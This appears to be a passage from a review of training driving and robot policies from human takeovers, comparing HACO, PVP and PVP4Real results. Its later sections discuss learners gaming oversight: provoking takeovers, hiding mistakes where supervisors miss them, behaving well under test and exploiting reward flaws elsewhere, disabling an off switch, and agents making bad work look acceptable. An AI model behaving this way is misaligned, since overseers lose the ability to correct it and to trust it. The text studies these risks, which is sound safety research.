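Li and colleagues reported 83 per cent success for HACO in 2022. A year later, Peng and colleagues reported 14 per cent for the same method in the same simulator, with 10,000 more training steps and more than twice as much human control. Li, Peng and Zhou co-wrote both papers, so the gap is hard to explain by the common problem of researchers choosing the wrong settings for a method they don't know well.

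The control device explains part of the gap. The first experiment used a steering wheel and the second used a keyboard. When Peng and colleagues ran HACO with a wheel, it reached 36 per cent, which still leaves a gap of 47 points.

The later paper also lists different training settings from the original. The batch size fell from 1,024 examples to 128 and the learning rate rose from 0.0001 to 0.0003, so each update was noisier and larger. The temperature in the loss that compares the two actions fell from 10 to 1. HACO's learned values have no firm bounds, so these changes could plausibly make its training unstable. Nobody seems to have compared the two sets of settings directly.

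People may also have supervised differently in the two experiments. They were in control for 28 per cent of the steps in the original and 53 per cent in the later one, which used a steering wheel. In the original paper, HACO's success rate fell to 40 per cent when people took over rarely and drove for long stretches, which is close to the 36 per cent in the later experiment. Long takeovers could therefore have caused the later result. But people could equally have been in control more because the network drove badly.

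Huang and colleagues report that HACO needed about 8,370 steps of human control in their experiments, almost the same as the 8,316 in the original paper. This would support the original result, but the two papers' experiments may not be independent, as noted earlier.

My best guess would be a mixture of device and settings, but the published evidence can't separate them.

A direct test would combine two sets of settings with two devices and run each combination three times. This would take 12 sessions of about an hour each, which is little work by the standards of this field.

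### An attempt to repeat the result

In *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) reran PVP in MetaDrive at Tianjin University, with a steering wheel and 50,000 steps. The table lists their success rates beside those from other papers.

| Method | HACO paper, 2022 | PVP paper, 2023 | Tianjin, 2025 | Cai and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Wheel | Keyboard | Wheel | Gamepad or keyboard |
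| Total steps | 30,000–50,000 | 40,000–51,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| HG-DAgger | 4% | 5% | 30% | – |
| IWR | 64% | 47% | 70% | 23% |
| HACO | 83% | 14% | – | 11% |
| PVP | – | 86% | 81% | 46% |

PVP's 81 per cent in Tianjin matches the 81 per cent that Peng and colleagues got with a wheel. IWR came much closer to PVP than it had in the original comparison, though it crashed four times per test drive. The order of IWR and HACO differs between the first two papers, so a ranking from any one paper is unreliable. The last column comes from the laboratory that developed PVP and covers a much shorter training run.

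Some of the PVP figures in the Tianjin result may not be new measurements, which weakens it as a replication. PVP's crashes per test drive, 0.898 ± 0.15, match the original figure exactly. Its 35.67 crashes in training also appear in the text as the average for the first stage of the team's own method. It is therefore hard to know how much weight to give the success rate.

The team's own variant, D-PVP, gives better support because a second laboratory got the central idea to work with a different learning algorithm. D-PVP keeps the labels of +1 and −1 and the reward-free value propagation, but learns a distribution of values and uses a randomly varying policy. Over three runs, it reached 83 per cent success, with 32 crashes in training and 0.31 per test drive.

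Li, Wang and colleagues then let the policy practise alone for another 950,000 steps with a hand-written reward. The new policy drove only where a learned estimate gave it a good enough chance of beating the old one. The success rate rose from 83 to 91 per cent, and crashes per test drive fell to 0.16. This stage added about 140 crashes, or 0.15 per 1,000 steps, compared with 8.9 per 1,000 for SAC trained from scratch. So takeovers may be especially useful for making later trial and error safer.

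SAC crashed 8,860 times in this paper, more than three times the total in the PVP paper. The Tianjin team trained on 20 scenes instead of 50, and the scenes may have been harder. Using MetaDrive in both papers is not enough to make their crash counts comparable.

Results can differ greatly under less favourable conditions. PVP reached 17 per cent after 20,000 steps when Xue, An and Yan had inexperienced students supervise it through a delayed keyboard connection.

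### PVP4Real on two robots

For PVP4Real, Peng and colleagues moved their tests from simulated roads to a four-wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged Unitree Go2. They trained each policy from scratch, and the 2,000 steps took less than 15 minutes.

In the navigation task, the delivery robot had to drive along a corridor 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, using only colour and depth images. It had to pass obstacles and moving people, and stop when someone suddenly stepped in front of it. In the person-following task, both robots had to stay between one and five metres from a walking person without losing sight of them. A separate program located the person in the camera image.

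Each test had 20 trials. The comparison policy used behaviour cloning on about 2,000 steps of human demonstration.

| Robot | Test | Behaviour cloning | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot | Driving straight | 25% | 100% |
| | Passing fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| | Passing a moving person | 45% | 90% |
| | Emergency stop | 60% | 100% |
| | Following straight ahead | 100% | 100% |
| | Following a left curve | 60% | 80% |
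| | Following a right curve | 60% | 100% |
| | Following, sudden stop | 45% | 85% |
| Unitree Go2 | Following straight ahead | 80% | 100% |
| | Following a left curve | 60% | 100% |
| | Following a right curve | 100% | 100% |
| | Following a sharp turn | 0% | 100% |
| | Following, sudden stop | 80% | 100% |

PVP4Real did at least as well as the cloned policy in every test. It succeeded in 248 of 260 trials, against 153 for the cloned policy, and that difference is far too large to come from chance variation among trials. The sharp turn is the most interesting case because the person never made one during training. The cloned policy lost sight of the person and turned the wrong way. PVP4Real's policy had probably met similar situations through its own errors, and the supervisor had shown it how to recover.

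Behaviour cloning was the only competitor on the real robots, so we can't tell whether HG-DAgger, IWR or ordinary PVP would have done as well. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between training runs, and a second session with another supervisor might have gone differently. In the corridor, the robot met an obstacle or a person every five metres, and each encounter counted as a trial. Twenty trials may therefore come from only about five trips, with fairly similar conditions within each.

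### How many test drives a safety claim needs

A perfect score in 20 emergency stops sounds reassuring, but a robot that fails one time in ten would achieve it 12 per cent of the time. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below p, this probability has to be at most 0.05:

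$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 29 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

One failure raises the number of trials needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 from about 3,000 to about 4,700. If the policy is retrained to fix the fault, it is a new policy and its count starts at zero. The same applies to a system that keeps learning while people use it.

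The tests in this field are much smaller. Twenty emergency stops without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 14 per cent, and two failures in 20 attempts to pass a moving person with a rate as high as 28 per cent. Even the Go2's 100 successes, counted as if all five tests were the same task, only lower the upper limit to 3 per cent. Cai and colleagues ran more tests, with 50 drives for each of five trained policies, or 250 per method.

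In MetaDrive, PVP failed to arrive in 14 per cent of drives and averaged 0.9 crashes per drive, so its failure rate is far above 1 in 1,000. Larger tests would still help to compare methods. Researchers would need about 1,300 drives for each policy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 86 and 82 per cent. They would also need several training runs of each method.

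Running 3,000 drives is practical in simulation. The human drivers in the Tianjin experiments took 50,000 steps to complete 100 drives, or about 50 seconds a drive, so 3,000 drives would take about 42 hours at normal speed and less on a fast computer. MetaDrive can generate as many new road layouts as needed, whereas the PVP experiments used 50 test scenes. On real roads, 3,000 drives would take weeks with a safety driver on board, and every takeover would have to count as a possible failure.

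## Whether training from takeovers makes a system do what people want

Peng and colleagues argue that learning from takeovers makes a car's behaviour fit human preferences better than a hand-written reward does. In their view, a reward function is only a way to get a system that behaves as people prefer, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about those preferences. Translating the preferences into a formula adds a step that can go wrong, which learning directly from people avoids.

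Their most direct evidence comes from the user study described earlier, in which the students also rated how well each car complied with their intentions. PVP scored 4.8 out of 5, IWR 4.0, and HACO and HG-DAgger 3.0 each. This suggests that PVP learns what a supervisor wants better than the other takeover methods do, but the study included no car trained on a hand-written reward, so the ratings don't test the main claim. The remaining evidence is success rates and crash counts, which a hand-written reward could also target.

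### Which errors disappear and which ones move

Training from takeovers avoids some errors of hand-written rewards. Nobody has to decide in advance how many metres of progress offset one crash. A supervisor can also object to behaviour that no engineer foresaw. A faulty formula will keep rewarding a car that drives in circles to collect points for progress, but a supervisor will soon take over.

Other errors come from the supervisor instead of the reward formula. A supervisor may fail to notice cyclists, just as an engineer may forget to include them in a reward. An engineer may also give a near miss too little weight, while PVP's labels give every mistake the same weight. The supervisor's reaction delay adds an error that a formula doesn't have, because a formula penalizes a collision at the step when it happens.

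A written reward also has the advantage that other people can check it. Knox and colleagues could calculate from the published formulas that seven rewards scored a crash higher than a parked car. A supervisor's standards show only in their takeovers and may change within an hour.

The theorem in the PVP paper assumes a supervisor who rarely makes mistakes. The main dispute is whether supervisors are that reliable, so the theorem doesn't settle whether training from takeovers makes a system do what people want.

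### When trouble pays

A learner can score well by getting a person to take over. Training can produce this behavior without producing any intention behind it, by making an action more frequent when a high value tends to follow it.

When Li and colleagues removed the takeover cost from HACO, the network learned to head for the edge of the road, where the person would step in. Driving alone, it averaged 85 on the simulator's reward, which it had not seen in training, compared with 349 for the full method.

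Peng and colleagues ran into a simpler version of the same problem when they gave a reward of +1 for every step under human control. With γ = 0.99, the discounted totals are as follows.

| Behaviour | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Drives well and never needs help | 0 |
| Makes one mistake at the start, which leads to a 50-step takeover, then drives well | 39.5 |
| Drives so badly that the person never hands back control | 100 |

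Each takeover adds reward for the behaviour that led to it, so better driving receives less reward. One would therefore expect more supervision not to help, and Peng and colleagues found that it didn't.

HACO counters this incentive by penalizing each takeover, and PVP does so by using +1 as a label for the value, which doesn't grow with the length of the takeover. Neither method comes with a proof that the system never gains by provoking a takeover. HACO's penalty is at most 2 per takeover. If its loss really acts like a hidden reward of about 0.5 per human step, as estimated earlier, five steps of human control would outweigh the largest penalty. The evidence that HACO's penalty works comes from experiments, in which takeovers became rarer during training and the car then drove well alone. As noted earlier, PVP can still assign a higher value to the path to a well-handled emergency than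 to a quiet road, so the incentive is much smaller but not gone.

### When nobody objects

Penalising takeovers gives a system an incentive to do nothing, since that is often the easiest way to avoid them. When Li and colleagues applied a constant penalty of 1 per takeover, their car stayed at its starting point. The simulated lander likewise never came down. A success signal can help by making inaction less rewarding, and a good prior policy by making it unlikely.

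A harder case is a policy that does the task but makes its mistakes where the supervisor is less likely to notice them. Suppose a car gets a reward of 0.5 for the time it saves by passing close to a cyclist, and a penalty of 1 for each takeover. The supervisor notices 90 per cent of close passes on the near side of the car and 30 per cent on the far side.

| Manoeuvre | Time saved | Expected takeover cost | Total |
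|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving plenty of room | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Close pass, near side | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Close pass, far side | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The best policy leaves room for cyclists on the near side but passes too close to those on the far side. Suppose the car meets 100 cyclists on each side and at first passes all of them too closely, resulting in 120 takeovers. After training there are 30. Takeovers have fallen by three quarters, but dangerous passes have fallen only by half, from 200 to 100, and all the remaining ones are on the side where the supervisor is less likely to prevent an accident.

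Without the reward for saving time, the policy would learn to leave room on both sides, but more slowly on the far side. A mistake that the supervisor never notices would still carry no penalty. Saunders and colleagues saw a similar effect when a classifier replaced the supervisor and their Road Runner agent found a corner of the screen that the classifier misjudged.

### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

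Theorists have asked whether a learner can be indifferent to interruptions, so that it neither provokes nor avoids them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) begins with a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and a person then shuts it down and carries it in. This lowers the expected reward for fetching a box to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to discourage it from going out.

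Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy:

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\theta\,I(s)\,\pi_{\text{int}}(a\mid s)+\bigl(1-\theta\,I(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a\mid s).$$

Here π is the learner's own policy, π_int is the policy imposed on it, and I(s) is the probability that a call for an interruption in state s should take effect. The factor θ lowers this probability, so the learner sometimes carries on after a person presses the button. A learner is *safely interruptible* if, for any pattern of interruptions, θ can rise towards 1 while π still approaches the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted again.

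Whether a learner has this property can depend on one term in its update. *Q-learning*, the temporal-difference update introduced earlier, uses the best action in the next state. *Sarsa*, another standard algorithm, uses the action the system carried out next, even if a person imposed it. Interruptions therefore lower Sarsa's estimates for the states where they happen.

One of the paper's proofs uses a small example with γ = 0.5. In the starting state, action b earns 0.9 and keeps the learner there. Action a earns 1 and leads to a second state, where the learner can earn another 1 unless an interruption forces it to take an action worth 0.

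| Choice | Value without interruptions | Value if at least half the visits to the second state end in interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Always a | 2.00 | at most 1.75 |
| Always b | 1.80 | 1.80 |

Q-learning converges to *a*, while Sarsa converges to *b*, which avoids the supervisor. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses an action drawn from the learner's own policy instead of the action the supervisor imposed.

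The proofs for these algorithms require a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and a learner that tries every action in every state infinitely often. The last requirement is why θ has to stay below 1. One schedule that works is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps taken and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, a system would still ignore about one interruption in ten after 30,000 steps, the length of the HACO run. With c = 0.01, it would ignore about one in 1,000 but learn much more slowly what happens when nobody interrupts. At either rate, a car would sometimes keep going when the driver tried to stop it.

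Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have already written a correct reward. Their result keeps interruptions from distorting that reward, which is a different problem from learning what people want without one.

The problem is harder when there is more than one learner. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2017) gives conditions that are sufficient for safe interruptibility when each agent learns about the group's joint actions, but not when each learns independently. Independent learners can still be safely interruptible if they can detect interruptions and discard the affected observations.

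### How different algorithms respond to an override

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this analysis to any case where the system carries out a different action from the one its policy chose, such as when a supervisor takes over or a motor is damaged. Its *modified-action Markov decision process* adds a function, P_A(a | π, s), to the usual description of states, actions and rewards. This function gives the probability that the system carries out action a in state s when its policy is π.

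Because P_A can depend on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who tests the policy elsewhere before trusting it. In Langlois and Everitt's example, an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. In simulation, it earns 0 for completing the task properly and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In reality, the same choices earn 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real attempt and the agent receives a penalty of 3. In 10 per cent of attempts, the agent ends up in the setting it did not choose.

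| Algorithm | Setting chosen | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Sarsa, using executed actions | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

(The averages follow from the rewards and the 10 per cent rule. A policy that chose reality and always completed the task would earn 1.8.)

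Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy and favour those that get the most reward. In all 100 training runs here, they produced a policy that behaves well under test and exploits the flaw in the reward outside the test. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning arguably preferable, even though it gets the least reward, because the supervisor can see that something is wrong with the reward.

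Q-learning provably converges to the policy that would be best without any overrides, provided that the system carries out every action in every state infinitely often. A good safety driver breaks this condition by preventing dangerous actions. If the driver always stops the car from driving off a bridge, the algorithm never observes what follows, so the proof doesn't cover the value it learns for that action.

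Ignoring overrides also has a drawback. In another test, an agent could pick up a bottle of whisky for a small reward, but many of its actions then became random. Q-learning took the whisky because it ignores differences between the actions it chooses and the actions that are executed, whatever the cause. The algorithms that avoided the whisky also learned to disable an off switch in a separate test.

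### Why these proofs do not cover HACO or PVP

To update the proxy value, HACO uses an action drawn from the learner's own policy, and PVP uses the best available action. Langlois and Everitt's analysis would class both as methods that ignore overrides if they learned from an ordinary reward. But when HACO was trained without its takeover cost, it learned to depend on human takeovers.

The proofs assume a reward that depends on the state and the executed action, regardless of who chose it. In HACO, PVP and RLIF, however, the learning signal depends on the takeover. Braking for a cone can get a label of +1 if the person does it during a takeover and no label if the network does it alone. Safe interruptibility requires that interruptions not affect the learned policy, but these methods use interruptions to learn what the policy should be.

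HIL-SERL comes closer to the setting the proofs assume because its reward depends on whether the task is done, not on who did it. The proofs don't strictly cover it either, since they concern tables of values for a finite number of states, while a robot arm works from camera images and a neural network. HIL-SERL also needs a success detector that matches what people want.

### A robot that is unsure what people want

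Another approach gives the system a reason to accept being stopped. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but doesn't know how much a planned action is worth to them. It can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the person can let it proceed or switch it off. The advantage of waiting is

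$$\Delta=\mathbb E\bigl[p_H(U)\,U\bigr]-\max\{\mathbb E[U],\,0\},$$

where U is the action's value to the person, and p_H(U) is the probability that the person allows it.

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.8 to an action being worth 10 and 0.2 to it being worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. Waiting for a person who always decides correctly is worth 8 on average, because the person stops the action when it would be bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse if the person is fully rational, and is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

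If people can make mistakes, whether the robot should wait for them depends on how sure it is that its action is good. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting in the example is worth 8 − 12e, which is better than acting if e is below one third. If the robot is instead 99 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so waiting is better only if the person errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting, and does worse by waiting if the person might be wrong.

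That may be the right behaviour, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. The same behaviour is dangerous when the robot's confidence is misplaced. Making the robot less sure than the evidence warrants would give it more reason to wait, but would also make it less useful.

The paper models human error with a formula in which serious mistakes are rarer than trivial ones, and it assumes that the robot's beliefs follow a normal distribution. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions unrealistic and extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of error. The original game also has only one round, and the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another source, it might have reason to disable the switch,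 learn what it needs from that source and then decide for itself.

HACO and PVP don't meet the main condition. They learn a single proxy value for each action and don't represent uncertainty about what the person wants, so nothing in their training rewards the car for waiting to be corrected. This makes little immediate difference in the driving experiments because the person can take control whatever the network outputs, although the network can still influence whether they see a reason to.

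### Where a supervisor is not enough

Even a method free of these incentives can learn only from what its supervisor can judge and do. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that PVP doesn't work for tasks that people can't demonstrate, such as making a six-legged robot walk by applying an exact force at each joint. Nobody could take over and control the robot this way, although people can watch two recordings and choose the better walk. RLIF needs only good judgement about when to intervene, so it works for more tasks, but the person still has to recognise a bad move while it is happening.

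This judgement is harder in fast tasks. In a grid world where the learner made discrete moves, Peng and colleagues showed the person each proposed action before the learner took it. They could not do this in the driving tasks, because people would not have had time to react. A supervisor in a car therefore judges from the situation on the road, after the car has begun to act.

Some harms appear too late for a takeover to prevent them. Hard braking can cause a collision several cars behind, and worn brakes may fail months later. The person at the wheel may see nothing wrong in either case. Pedestrians and other drivers also have preferences, but they can't take over the car. HAIM-DRL's penalty for disturbing traffic covers one of these preferences, and engineers had to write it by hand.

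Supervisors can also disagree. Suppose some overtake a slow cyclist on a narrow road and others wait behind. If 70 per cent of PVP's labelled steps favour overtaking, the average label is 0.4 for overtaking and −0.4 for waiting. The car will always overtake, so the minority's preference has no effect.

Training on these labels also gives more weight to supervisors who take over more often. If one of two supervisors takes over every time the car does something they dislike, and the other only one time in four, the first supplies 80 per cent of the labels in situations where they disagree. A penalty per takeover likewise gives the more nervous supervisor more influence. Li and colleagues had one participant in each experiment, so their results don't show how HACO handles conflicting instructions. Someone who trains a fleet on many drivers' takeovers has to decide whose preferences count and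 by how much, a kind of choice that hand-written rewards also require.

### From cars to language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that uses a model such as a chatbot to carry out tasks, for example editing files or filling in forms. Its user can stop it, finish a step by hand and let it continue. The record then contains a rejected action and a correction, as it does when a driver takes over from a self-driving car.

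The incentives should carry over, because they come from the learning signal rather than from anything specific to driving. A bonus for every step the user completes would reward drafts that need a lot of repair. A penalty for every correction would reward doing very little, or making mistakes that users rarely notice.

The favourable results from driving probably don't carry over to writing tasks. A car encounters similar situations many times an hour, and its action is two numbers that an algorithm can easily compare with the driver's. A user's correction to a contract, however, may never apply to another document. HACO's takeover cost also has no obvious equivalent for text, because two paragraphs can differ by one word and mean different things.

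The absence of a correction is also weaker evidence of approval in programming than in driving. A driver has to watch the road, but a user may accept a 200-line change to a program without reading it. An algorithm that treats this acceptance as approval will learn from errors that nobody noticed.

The agent's output can also directly affect the supervisor's judgement. Langlois and Everitt warn that training could favour a policy that only appears acceptable to its supervisor. A self-driving car has few ways to do this, but an agent that writes explanations of its own work can make a bad action sound reasonable. Developers could measure part of this risk by placing known errors in an agent's work and counting how many users catch with and without its explanations.
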